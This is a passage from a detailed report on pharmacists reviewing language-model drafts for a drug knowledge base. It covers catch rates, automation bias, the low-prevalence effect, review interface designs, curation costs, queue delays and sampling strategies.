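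The study is good evidence that primed checks do little to reduce errors, but it included too few independent checks (36) to show whether those work. A pharmacist who reads the model's draft before the label is also making a primed check, and drafts can sway the people who review them. A publisher could therefore require a pharmacist to approve every entry, get nearly perfect compliance, and still do little to reduce errors.

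The results were better when nurses chose to double-check a dose that no rule required them to. They did so for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 0.71 times those for doses they did not double-check. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have a reason to. But the nurses who chose to double-check may also have differed in other ways, such as being more careful in general, and an observational study can't separate these explanations.

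*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with a single check and 2.12 with a double-check. The second nurse seems to have prevented about 29% of the errors that the first would have let through, which is closer to the pessimistic 40% in the two-reader example than to 80%. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors, partly because most studies did not establish whether the checks were independent.

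Simulations can measure a catch rate more directly because researchers know which errors are present. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff worked through a scenario with planted hazards. 55% noticed that the drug had the wrong strength or form, 55% noticed a documented allergy, and 63% noticed that a drug had expired. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, staff caught none of the 29 errors that were still correctable when they reached the double-check. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but did not notice the error. In the other 15, the check did not include that step.

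A pharmacist reviewing knowledge base entries at a desk has much more time than a team trying to resuscitate a child, and so is unlikely to miss nearly every error. The more relevant finding is that a reviewer can miss an error either by looking at the incorrect field and accepting it or by never looking at that field. Better training might help in the first case, while a fixed list of fields to compare with the label could help in the second. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research on nurses, also warns that a documented check is not necessarily independent or attentive.

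### Rare errors are easier to miss

The catch rate is fixed in the calculations above, but it may fall as drafts improve, because people are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. Wolfe and colleagues first tested this in the laboratory, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People missed the target 7% of the time when it was present in half of the displays, and 30% of the time when it was present in 1% of them.

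Even so, reviewers missed fewer targets in total when targets were rarer. In 10,000 displays, those rates would produce 350 misses if half the displays contained a target, but only 30 if 1% did. At those rates, better drafts would still leave fewer errors after review. A smaller improvement, however, could increase the number of errors accepted. In an invented example, a new model reduces wrong drafts from 5% to 3%, but reviewers become less careful and their catch rate drops from 80% to 60%. They would then accept 120 wrong entries in 10,000 instead of 100. A publisher should therefore measure the catch rate again whenever it changes the model.

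The effect also seems to apply to individual kinds of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for 78 illegal items in a game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A pharmacist who often sees misspelled drug names may become very good at finding them and still miss a tenfold dose error if the model makes one only once in several thousand entries. The average catch rate could be high even if reviewers missed the rarest and most dangerous errors.

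*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% even among radiologists, who may look for cancers that are present in as few as 0.3% of cases. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A pharmacist's attention could easily wander in the same way while reviewing hundreds of correct drafts in a row.

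It is uncertain how far these results apply to reading. In a visual search, people decide when to stop looking, and they tend to stop earlier when targets are rare, but a pharmacist comparing a short entry with the matching passage has only a few things to check. People can also do fairly well at finding rare items in text. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* reports a randomised trial in which people read research summaries and found 87% of those that were relevant. But those readers were looking for relevant studies, not for mistakes in plausible sentences.

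Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed, including slowing people down and showing them which parts of a display they had not looked at. Adding targets whose location the researchers know does work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a T that was present in 10% of displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each answer, the students found more of the Ts in the original displays without raising more false alarms. The benefit depended on the extra targets resembling the original ones, so planting misspelled drug names would probably not help pharmacists find wrong doses.

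Airport security uses a version of this method. Software adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage, records how many the screener finds, and shows a message when one was fake. A publisher could plant errors in its review queue in the same way, as long as it reliably removed them afterwards.

Planting errors would also give the publisher a direct estimate of its catch rate, which neither Lector nor SafeRx has. If reviewers caught 80 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate would plausibly be between 71% and 87%. If 5% of drafts were wrong and reviewers rejected 2% of the correct ones, the error rate after review would then be between 0.7% and 1.5%. The publisher could test for omissions by removing a correct draft from a label's set and seeing whether the reviewer notices.

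## Automation bias in people who review model drafts

Reviewers miss some errors by chance and others because the errors are rare, but they may also miss errors because the draft has influenced them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it misses, instead of checking independently. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) distinguish commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong suggestion, from omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it.

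Suppose a label limits a drug to 3 g a day and warns against using it in kidney disease, but the model drafts a limit of 4 g and leaves out the warning. A pharmacist reviewing the draft would make a commission error by approving the 4 g limit, or an omission error by not noticing that the warning is missing.

People also miss errors without a machine, so a missed error is not always a sign of automation bias. Measuring the bias requires knowing how often similar reviewers make the same mistake without the machine's output, and some of the studies below lack that comparison. Participants in the studies checked prescriptions, pills, diagnoses and messages to patients, but none decided whether to admit drug entries to a knowledge base.

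### Assistance usually helps

Pharmacists can do much better with a language model's help than alone. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital. For each prescription, one worked alone and the other had help from a model, Qwen3-14B. The model received the relevant parts of each drug's package insert and wrote an alert when it found a problem.

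| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.2% |
| Faulty prescriptions found (sensitivity) | 55% | 100% | 98% |
| Correct prescriptions passed (specificity) | 94% | 90% | 97% |
| Average time per prescription | 2.33 minutes | Not comparable | 1.12 minutes |

The model flagged 15 prescriptions that an expert panel had judged appropriate. The pharmacists dismissed 10 of these flags and accepted five. The panel later reviewed prescriptions it had passed but others had flagged, and decided that three were faulty after all. The published figures imply that all three were among the five, so the pharmacists may have accepted only two of 12 false alarms. But the panel knew by then that others had flagged these prescriptions, and this could have swayed its judgment too.

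This is an encouraging result on commission errors, although the sample is tiny. The study could not test omission errors in the same way, because the model flagged all 62 faulty prescriptions. Still, the pharmacists may have used the alerts to decide where to look. They reported no problems in the 136 prescriptions that the model had not flagged. Without the model, they had wrongly objected to 9 of 151 correct prescriptions, a rate that would have produced about eight objections among the 136. The lack of an alert may have rightly reassured them, or they may have barely looked. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may rely on the alerts and neglect everything else.

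The sample also contained no dangerous interactions or confirmed contraindications, which are among the most important facts in a drug knowledge base. The model still made false statements about 10 of the prescriptions when it had the package inserts, and eight of those statements were about interactions.

An earlier study found a smaller and less certain benefit. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, wrote 40 complex fictional cases from 16 specialties, containing 91 prescribing errors. Six pharmacists in Singapore correctly identified 61% of the errors with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 46% without it. The differences between the pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Pharmacists using the model did best on errors that could cause serious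 harm, finding 66% of them, about one and a half times the share they found alone.

For wrong dosing regimens, however, the pharmacists' accuracy fell from 52% without the model to 43% with it. They had their hospitals' dosing guidelines, which the model lacked, and may have followed its bad advice instead of checking them. But Ong and colleagues do not separate the cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong. With six pharmacists, the drop could also be due to chance.

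A model that is rarely wrong can help reviewers far more than it harms them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. With its help, pathologists got 477 diagnoses right that they had got wrong without it, and lost accuracy on 32. Only 12 of those 32 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error.

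That is clearly a good trade-off for patients, but average accuracy is the wrong measure for reviewing drafts before they enter a knowledge base. A reviewer can improve accuracy only when a draft is wrong, so the most relevant studies are those that planted errors.

### What people do when the advice is wrong

Lyell and colleagues asked 120 students in their last two years of medical school to prescribe for nine fictional patients. One of the drugs on each patient's list was clearly unsafe for that patient. The prescribing software gave correct alerts in three cases and no alerts in another three. In the remaining three, it failed to flag the unsafe drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one.

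| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe drug | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out the safe drug | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The students did much worse with faulty alerts than they had with no alerts, even though the software included a respected drug reference and the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check. Longer cases and interruptions made no significant difference. However, whenever the software missed a danger, it also gave a false alarm about another drug. Some students may have stopped looking because they thought they had already found the problem, so a system that gave no alert in those cases might have done less harm.

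Pharmacists checking pills were less susceptible to automation bias. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 American pharmacists to compare photographs of filled bottles with reference photographs. Each made 100 decisions alone and 100 with an image-recognition system. Half the pharmacists saw only whether the system classified the pills as a match, while the other half also saw a chart of its uncertainty. The table shows how often they made the right decision.

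| Contents of the bottle and AI advice | No AI | AI advice | AI advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises accepting | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI advises accepting | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI advises rejecting | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

When the system wrongly approved a drug, pharmacists who saw only its advice did slightly worse than pharmacists working alone. However, each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so their 76.7% accuracy represents 23 of 30 decisions, too few to distinguish a small effect from chance. The evidence is firmer for false alarms, in which the system advised rejecting a correct drug, because each group made 240 decisions. False alarms lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points, or by 8 points when pharmacists also saw the uncertainty chart. In knowledge-base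 review, the equivalent would be a warning that leads a pharmacist to reject a correct draft.

The pharmacists may have resisted bad advice better than the students because they were more experienced. But they could also check the advice very easily, because the correct answer was always on the screen next to the item, while the students had to open a reference and search it.

A study by Biro and colleagues, published in April 2025, more closely resembles the review of written drafts. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and could edit them before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors, and Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one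 faulty reply.

If 13 to 15 physicians missed each error, the catch rate was between 25% and 35%. If 5% of the drafts for a knowledge base were wrong, reviewers who caught 30% of the errors would leave about 3.6% of accepted entries wrong. But the study had no group that wrote replies without drafts, so it did not measure how many of the misses the drafts caused.

Training does not seem to solve the problem. In the 2025 randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. The physicians diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

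Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the score averages all six cases, the effect on the three with flawed advice may have been about twice as large. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the flawed advice may have been even larger. But the comparison group had good advice instead of none, so part of the gap could come from losing that help rather than from harm caused by the errors.

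Experience gives reviewers some protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A publisher that starts with well-documented medicines, as Pharmdata did, may build the same kind of trust in its reviewers before they reach the difficult drafts.

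All these experiments contained far more errors than a review step with good drafts would. Half of the recommendations were wrong for one group in Qazi and colleagues' trial, and Lester and colleagues deliberately lowered their system's accuracy from 98% to 79%. People tend to miss targets more often when they are rare, so reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors in routine work than in these studies.

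Participants may also have become unusually sceptical. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 50 pharmacists rated their trust in the pill-checking system on a 100-point scale after each decision. Ratings changed by about 16 points after an AI error and by 3 points after a correct recommendation. But the software always showed these pharmacists whether the system had been right. A pharmacist who accepts a wrong entry while reviewing drafts for a knowledge base may never find out, and so has no reason to trust the model less.

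### How entry review differs from bedside decisions

A pharmacist reviewing a drug entry should be able to catch errors more easily than a doctor treating a patient. Nobody is waiting for treatment, and the pharmacist can consult a colleague or return the entry for revision. The correct answer is also usually in a document, whereas a doctor often has to diagnose from incomplete information.

Other differences could make errors harder to catch. A doctor may notice that a suggestion does not fit the patient, but a reviewer has no patient to check the draft against. Reviewing hundreds of similar entries is also monotonous, and a publisher that sets a daily quota would add time pressure.

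Access to the source is useful only if the reviewer consults it. In an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students worked without real patients and were told to use a reference they had at hand, yet most still missed the dangers that faulty software failed to flag. Most possible remedies are ways to get reviewers to look at the source, or to look more carefully.

### Reading the label before the draft

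One remedy is to have the pharmacist read the label and form an opinion before seeing the model's draft, so that the draft can't influence that first reading. Kim and colleagues summarise two earlier studies of other tasks, which had opposite results. Yin and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed cases more accurately when the AI's advice came after their own initial diagnosis. Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's findings first, because those who had already decided rarely changed their minds.

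*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so the order alone seems unlikely to determine whether a review is good or bad.

Reviewers' tendency to stick to their first answer may be less of a problem when they check drug facts than when they read scans. Radiologists who disagree with an AI system have only their own judgement to rely on, but a pharmacist who writes "3 g" and then sees "4 g" in the draft can return to the label. The software could ask the pharmacist to enter the most important facts, such as dose limits and contraindications, before seeing the draft, and then show only where the two differ. The pharmacist would still need to recheck the label for each difference.

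Reading the label first also lets the pharmacist notice facts missing from the draft, but it takes longer. A compromise would be to highlight the relevant passages but hide the draft until the pharmacist has answered. Lester and colleagues cite a study by Gajos and Mamykina that tested something similar by giving people the AI's explanation without its recommendation. People made better decisions whether or not they also saw the recommendation, but only those who saw the explanation alone learned from the task.

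### Showing the exact passage

Showing the source text next to each drafted fact makes checking much easier. The drug companies Bayer and Roche have built systems that do this for old reports of animal safety studies. *From archive to resource* (Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models extract details such as whether the animals had fasted before a blood test. For each detail, the system returns the value, the exact words that support it, the page number and the name of the section.

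These links helped the curators distinguish two kinds of error. Sometimes the model had used a part of the report that did not contain the answer, often because an earlier step had dropped a page or the instructions were too vague. In other cases, it had found the right passage but drawn the wrong answer from it. The researchers could then fix the page processing or rewrite the instructions. A drug publisher could record the same distinction whenever a pharmacist rejects a draft.

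At Bayer, an expert took about 25 minutes to extract 44 details from a report by hand, while the system took 1.6 minutes, not including human checking. On 39 reports that the researchers had not used to develop the system, its output combined with Bayer's existing database reached 95% precision and 99% recall for 28 of the details. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues write that the links sped up checking because curators had less to search for, but they did not measure how many errors the curators caught. The curators also worked on the reference answers with the model's help, so if they accepted a wrong value, the evaluation could have counted it as correct.

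A source passage is not enough to help curators catch some errors. When one report mentioned "Mauritian cynomolgus monkeys", Roche's system recorded Mauritius as the company that had supplied them. It also confused the drugs used to anaesthetise animals with those used to kill them. In such cases, the passage contains the words in the draft, so a hurried curator might see the match and accept the draft.

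Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how strongly such a match can mislead people. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources and judged whether each source supported it. After that, they could change their own answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the physicians' response to wrong answers depended heavily on the sources:

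| | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Model wrong, physician right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most physicians who had first committed to the right answer abandoned it. Forming an opinion before seeing the model's output therefore gave them only limited protection. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the sources. Misleading sources may have been more common on difficult questions, where the physicians were already less sure of their answers.

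Physicians were very good at resisting wrong answers that had no apparent support. Software could therefore send back any draft without a matching passage before it reaches a pharmacist. The remaining drafts would include the more dangerous cases, in which the passage seems to support the draft.

When a rule has exceptions, the pharmacist probably needs more than the single sentence the model selected. For example, the French rule on methadone is stricter for citalopram than for most other drugs. A model that missed this exception would probably quote only the general rule, and the quotation would support its mistake. Showing the surrounding paragraph would give the pharmacist a chance to see the exception.

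Other evidence also suggests that showing reviewers the source passage will have only modest benefits. The 2019 trial of data extraction found that links to the source did not reduce errors, and *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not stop biased AI advice from lowering clinicians' accuracy. Showing the passage is still worthwhile because it makes a careful check faster, but a publisher shouldn't assume that it makes reviewers more careful.

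### Displaying uncertainty

Software could also show how likely each draft is to be wrong. In Lester and colleagues' study, pharmacists with the uncertainty chart rejected more of the wrong drugs that the system had approved, but the difference was only two decisions out of 30. The chart also seems to have made the pharmacists generally more cautious. They rejected 5.9% of the drugs that the system had correctly approved, compared with 0.8% in the other group.

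Better evidence comes from the Pakistan team's second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The team gave 72 physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in the advice for three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score and a red, yellow or green light. Three models from different families produced the scores. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on the cases than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

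This is one of the few remedies supported by a randomised trial, though the confidence interval is wide and includes quite small effects. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

A publisher could do something similar by using several models to compare each draft with the label. But the models might all misread the same sentence and give a wrong entry a green light, which could make a pharmacist more likely to accept it than if there were no light. Green lights might also lead reviewers to skim, much as the medical students overlooked dangers when no alert appeared. To find out whether this happens, reviewers would need to check a random sample of green entries as thoroughly as the red ones.

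Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, studied 30 pharmacists and found that showing uncertainty increased their trust in a pill-checking system. This increase alone is not evidence that the display works, because higher trust is desirable only if pharmacists trust the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

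### Requiring a written reason

Lector requires a written reason even for an acceptance, which could make reviewers think before they decide. None of the experiments above tested this directly, but the software in Lyell and colleagues' study shows how requiring reasons could backfire. Students had to give a reason to override an alert but not to remove the drug as it advised, so following the alert was easier than disagreeing with it. They followed 64% of the false alarms, though the experiment did not test how much the extra step contributed.

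A curation gate would have the same problem if the pharmacist could approve a draft with one click but had to explain a rejection. Lector is designed to avoid this by requiring a reason for acceptances too, but reviewers may soon write "agrees with label" every time, which takes a second and doesn't show that they checked the label.

A more specific requirement would be harder to meet without checking the label. For a dose limit, the pharmacist could copy the number and any conditions from the label into an empty field. For a contraindication, the pharmacist could select the sentence that supports it before seeing the model's choice. The software could then compare the pharmacist's entry with the model's. Unlike a general statement of agreement, this would also leave a record that an auditor can check.

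### Using planted errors to test the remedies

Besides measuring its overall catch rate, a publisher could use planted errors to compare versions of the review screen, for example with and without the surrounding paragraph. It would randomly assign the errors to the different versions and compare how many the pharmacists catch. To measure automation bias itself, the publisher would need some pharmacists to work from the same labels without a draft, as some of the students in Lyell and colleagues' cases worked without alerts. If pharmacists given a wrong draft record the wrong dose more often than those without one, the draft is probably responsible.

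The planted errors should resemble the mistakes that the model makes. SafeRx's log of pharmacists' corrections would be a good source, but it leaves out errors that every pharmacist has missed, so the publisher should add some from independent audits of accepted entries.

For such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 70% to 85%, a publisher would need about 120 planted errors for each version of the screen, or 240 in total. If one entry in 50 contained a planted error, the pharmacists would have to review 12,000 entries, which is more than the number of pairs in SafeRx.

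A small publisher could run a separate test session in which errors are much more common. Pharmacists would probably be more alert than usual, so their catch rate would be higher than in normal work. Comparing the two screens should still be informative, since the pharmacists would be equally alert with both.

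## What review costs, and ways to review less

SafeRx contains 9,932 pairs of interacting substances. If a pharmacist spent five minutes on each, reviewing them all would take about 830 hours, or roughly half a working year. A second reader would double that. Neither figure includes the work that follows when a label changes.

### Is five minutes realistic?

The five-minute figure is an assumption, but curators of a similar database have recorded their times. The Comparative Toxicogenomics Database collects published findings on how chemicals affect health. The drug company Pfizer used text-mining software to select 88,629 articles for it, and five curators read them in about a year. *A CTD–Pfizer collaboration* (Davis, Wiegers and colleagues, 2013) reports an average of 5.5 minutes per article on drugs and diseases, and 15.9 minutes per article on how drugs affect processes such as cell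 death. The articles in the second set also contained more facts. Dividing the total time by the number of facts recorded gives about 2.3 minutes per fact for both sets.

That figure includes emails and meetings, as well as articles that the curators read and rejected, but the work was simpler than checking a drug interaction. Curators used only the abstract for almost four-fifths of the articles they recorded, and most facts were plain links between a drug and a disease. A SafeRx record also has an effect, a mechanism, a recommendation and a severity tier. A careful reviewer would also search the label for missing interactions.

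Curators can work faster when software drafts entries for them. *Can we replace curation with information extraction software?* describes a tool that filled in forms for curators to approve or change, and reports that they worked 2.5 times as fast at one biology database and ten times as fast at another. The tool was only moderately accurate, though, and people who approve drafts faster may be checking them less carefully.

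Five minutes is therefore plausible for a pair, but the true figure could be much lower or higher:

| Time per pair | One reader | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 minutes | 380 hours | 760 hours |
| 5 minutes | 830 hours | 1,655 hours |
| 15 minutes | 2,480 hours | 4,970 hours |

Karp (2016), in *How much does curation cost?*, reports that EcoCyc spent $2.1 million on curation over five years and added 9,606 publications, or $219 per publication. Some curators worked in Mexico and Australia, and Karp estimates that the cost at a US university would have been about $320 per publication. These figures leave out software, the website and quality assurance. They also cover much more than checking a draft, since EcoCyc's curators write long summaries and fill in many kinds of field. If a pharmacist cost $80 an hour including overheads, $320 would pay for four hours, and a single review of all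 the SafeRx pairs would cost about $66,000.

Label changes add review work every year. SafeRx has 237 interaction records for phenytoin, so a major revision of that drug's label could mean reviewing up to 237 records again, which would take about 20 hours. If a quarter of all pairs needed another review each year, one reader would spend about 207 hours a year on them.

### Processing time and checking time

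Some claims about how much time language models save don't count the time people spend checking the output. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built AskFDALabel, which uses Llama 3.1 70B to find side effects in drug labels. BioPharm International's *Transforming Drug Safety Through Artificial Intelligence, Large Language Models* (2026) claims that AskFDALabel reviewed 211 drugs for liver injury in about 15 minutes, compared with an estimated 40 to 60 hours by hand. The article cites the FDA researchers' paper, but neither of these times appears in that paper's main text.

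*Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on another task, the system took 160 minutes to list the side effects of 200 drugs, or 180 minutes when the researchers allowed longer answers. Reviewers from the FDA and the National Institutes of Health had taken years to mark up 200 labels by hand.

The 160 minutes are processing time on four powerful graphics chips and exclude human checking. The years of human work are also a poor comparison, because those reviewers were building a reference set with more than 26,000 marked terms. In the liver injury test, the researchers examined 14 disagreements between the system and earlier human readers but do not report how long this took.

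Checking could easily take longer than drafting. The 200 hand-marked labels contained about 13,000 distinct terms. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 108 hours, roughly 40 times as long as the model took. A fair comparison would time people working alone against people checking the model's output, as Liu and colleagues did with prescriptions. Their pharmacists took about half as long with the model. That is a useful saving, but far smaller than the one BioPharm International describes.

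### How a backlog becomes a wait

Little's law, a basic result about queues, links the number of entries waiting to the time each one waits:

average wait = average number waiting / number that arrive per day

The law applies when entries leave the queue as fast as they arrive. If 600 entries are waiting and reviewers decide on 20 a day, a new entry will wait 30 working days. At five minutes each, those 20 decisions take only 100 minutes a day. A long wait can therefore come from an old backlog that the publisher never assigned anyone extra time to clear, even if the pharmacist isn't overworked.

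If 25 entries arrive each working day and reviewers still handle 20, the queue grows by five a day. After 60 working days it will have grown from 600 entries to 900, and a new entry will wait 45 working days. Reviewers could clear the original 600 in 30 working days by handling 40 a day while 20 arrived. A publisher that queued all 9,932 SafeRx pairs at once would need about two years to clear them at 20 a day, even if no label changes added to the queue.

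Reviewing urgent entries first greatly shortens their wait and delays the rest only slightly. If two of the 20 entries that arrive each day are new contraindications and reviewers handle them the same day, the other 18 wait about 33 days instead of 30. However, the publisher has to recognise an urgent entry before anyone has reviewed it.

### When waiting is riskier than publishing

A correct warning does not protect anyone while it waits for review. Suppose a regulator adds a contraindication that applies to 50 prescriptions a day among a publisher's users. During a six-week wait, doctors would write 2,100 of those prescriptions without an alert. The missing mianserin alert left a similar gap for six months, although the cause was a fault rather than a review delay.

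Publishing the draft immediately with a "provisional" mark would shorten the gap, but some drafts are wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the draft is right, *m* the daily harm from not showing a true warning, and *f* the daily harm from showing a false one. Publishing is safer when:

*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

If 95% of draft warnings are right, publishing them before review is safer than waiting as long as a missing warning does more than one-nineteenth as much harm as a false one. Most new contraindications should easily meet that condition. A longer wait for review increases the harm from both missing and false warnings, so the choice matters more, but the safer option stays the same.

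False warnings might lead a doctor to stop an anticoagulant that a patient needs, and they add to alert fatigue. If the model often invents contraindications, *p* falls and the case for publishing weakens.

It is usually better to wait for review when a draft removes a warning or raises a dose limit. Suppose a draft raises the daily maximum from 3 g to 4 g. Waiting would mean that some patients get a slightly less effective dose for a few weeks if the new limit is right, but publishing could cause overdoses if it is wrong. A reasonable rule would allow provisional entries to add or strengthen a warning, but never to remove or weaken one. It would also exclude entries such as Lector's "normative silence", which a doctor could take as reassurance.

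A provisional entry should show the sentence from the drug label that supports it and have a deadline for review. Without a deadline, the publisher could leave entries provisional for years, and the database would in effect be unreviewed. Prescribing software would also have to show that an entry is provisional, so that doctors can allow for the uncertainty.

A still safer option is to publish only a notice that the label has changed. Software can compare two versions of a label and show "the interactions section changed on this date, review pending", with a link to the new text. The doctor has to read that text, but the notice can't contain an invented fact. This would also follow the rule in PATOS-Lector-PRISMA that no unreviewed draft may reach users.

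### Reviewing the most severe entries

A publisher can also reduce the backlog by reviewing less, most naturally by concentrating on the interactions that could do the most harm. In SafeRx, 4,630 pairs are in Tier 1, so reviewing only those would take about 390 hours instead of 830.

Review by tier has a weakness because the model often assigns the tier. If it wrongly puts a deadly combination in Tier 3, the reviewer won't see the entry. A pharmacist who reviewed only Tier 1 would have missed the SafeRx record on flurbiprofen and other NSAIDs, which GPT-5 had put in Tier 2.

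Selecting entries for review by features that the model does not control would be safer. A publisher could review every entry on drugs with a narrow margin between a useful and a toxic dose, such as warfarin. It could also search the labels for words such as "contraindicated" and "fatal", and review every entry drawn from the passages that contain them. Reviewers would still need to check some of the remaining entries, because a label can describe a serious danger in mild language.

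### Reviewing where models disagree

Another approach is to give two models the same task and send a pharmacist only the cases where their answers differ. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extracting Clinical Guideline Information Using Two Large Language Models*, using 385 recommendations about how a patient's genes should affect the choice or dose of a drug. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each classified every recommendation 20 times. The main options were to do nothing, consider a different dose, change the drug or monitor side effects. Five pharmacists classified the same recommendations independently and then agreed on the correct answers.

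The researchers tried two rules for deciding which cases needed a pharmacist:

| Send to a pharmacist if | Sent | Not sent | Wrong among those not sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models' most frequent answers differ | 44 | 341 | 1 |
| No answer appears in at least 24 of the 40 runs | 11 | 374 | 2 |

Comparing GPT-4o's output with Gemini's sent 44 of 385 cases to a pharmacist, including 24 of the 25 recommendations that GPT-4o got wrong. At five minutes each, reviewing those 44 cases would take less than four hours, compared with 32 hours for all 385. Running both models cost $0.76.

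The second rule saves more time, but an answer can pass even if one model rarely gives it. An answer reaches 24 runs if one model gives it in all 20 of its runs and the other gives it in only four.

Two of the three errors involved old antidepressants, trimipramine and imipramine. Their guidelines, which had the same wording, recommend another drug for patients with some gene variants and a lower dose for patients with others. The pharmacists chose "change medication", while the models' accepted answer was to consider a different dose. The first rule missed the trimipramine error and the second missed the imipramine error. Using both rules would have caught all three errors, with at most 55 cases to review. A template that allowed more than one answer might also have prevented the two antidepressant errors, since the correct advice depends on the patient.

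But this kind of comparison cannot detect an error that both models make consistently. The published figures imply that both were wrong on eight recommendations. Independent mistakes would have produced about two such cases, so the models tended to be wrong on the same ones. The comparison worked so well because their wrong answers differed in seven of the eight. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be more alike.

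Sorting a short recommendation into a few categories is also easier than drafting entries from a label. The researchers supplied each recommendation, so the models could not overlook one. If two models read a whole label and both miss a warning, they produce no disagreement to flag. Even for the simpler task, one error among 341 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.6%.

### Checking a random sample

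Some databases are too large for people to review in full. *LINGSHU* (Hua, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes a knowledge graph of symptoms, diseases and treatments with 39.47 million relation records. Reviewing every record once, at five minutes each, would take about 2,000 working years. The graph's developers include human verification in their process, but people can have examined only a small part of it.

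Reviewers can estimate the accuracy of such a collection by checking a random sample. In *Automated Construction of Medical Indicator Knowledge Graphs* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed 240 facts that a language model had extracted from clinical guidelines and confirmed 212 (88%). If the 240 were a random sample, the true error rate would plausibly be between 8% and 16%.

Sampling measures errors but removes very few. If a collection contained 10,000 such facts, about 1,170 would be wrong, and correcting the 28 in the sample would leave more than 1,100. The sample is useful only if a bad result leads to further work, such as rejecting the batch or rewriting the instructions. Wang and colleagues use their experts' feedback to improve the prompts and extraction rules.

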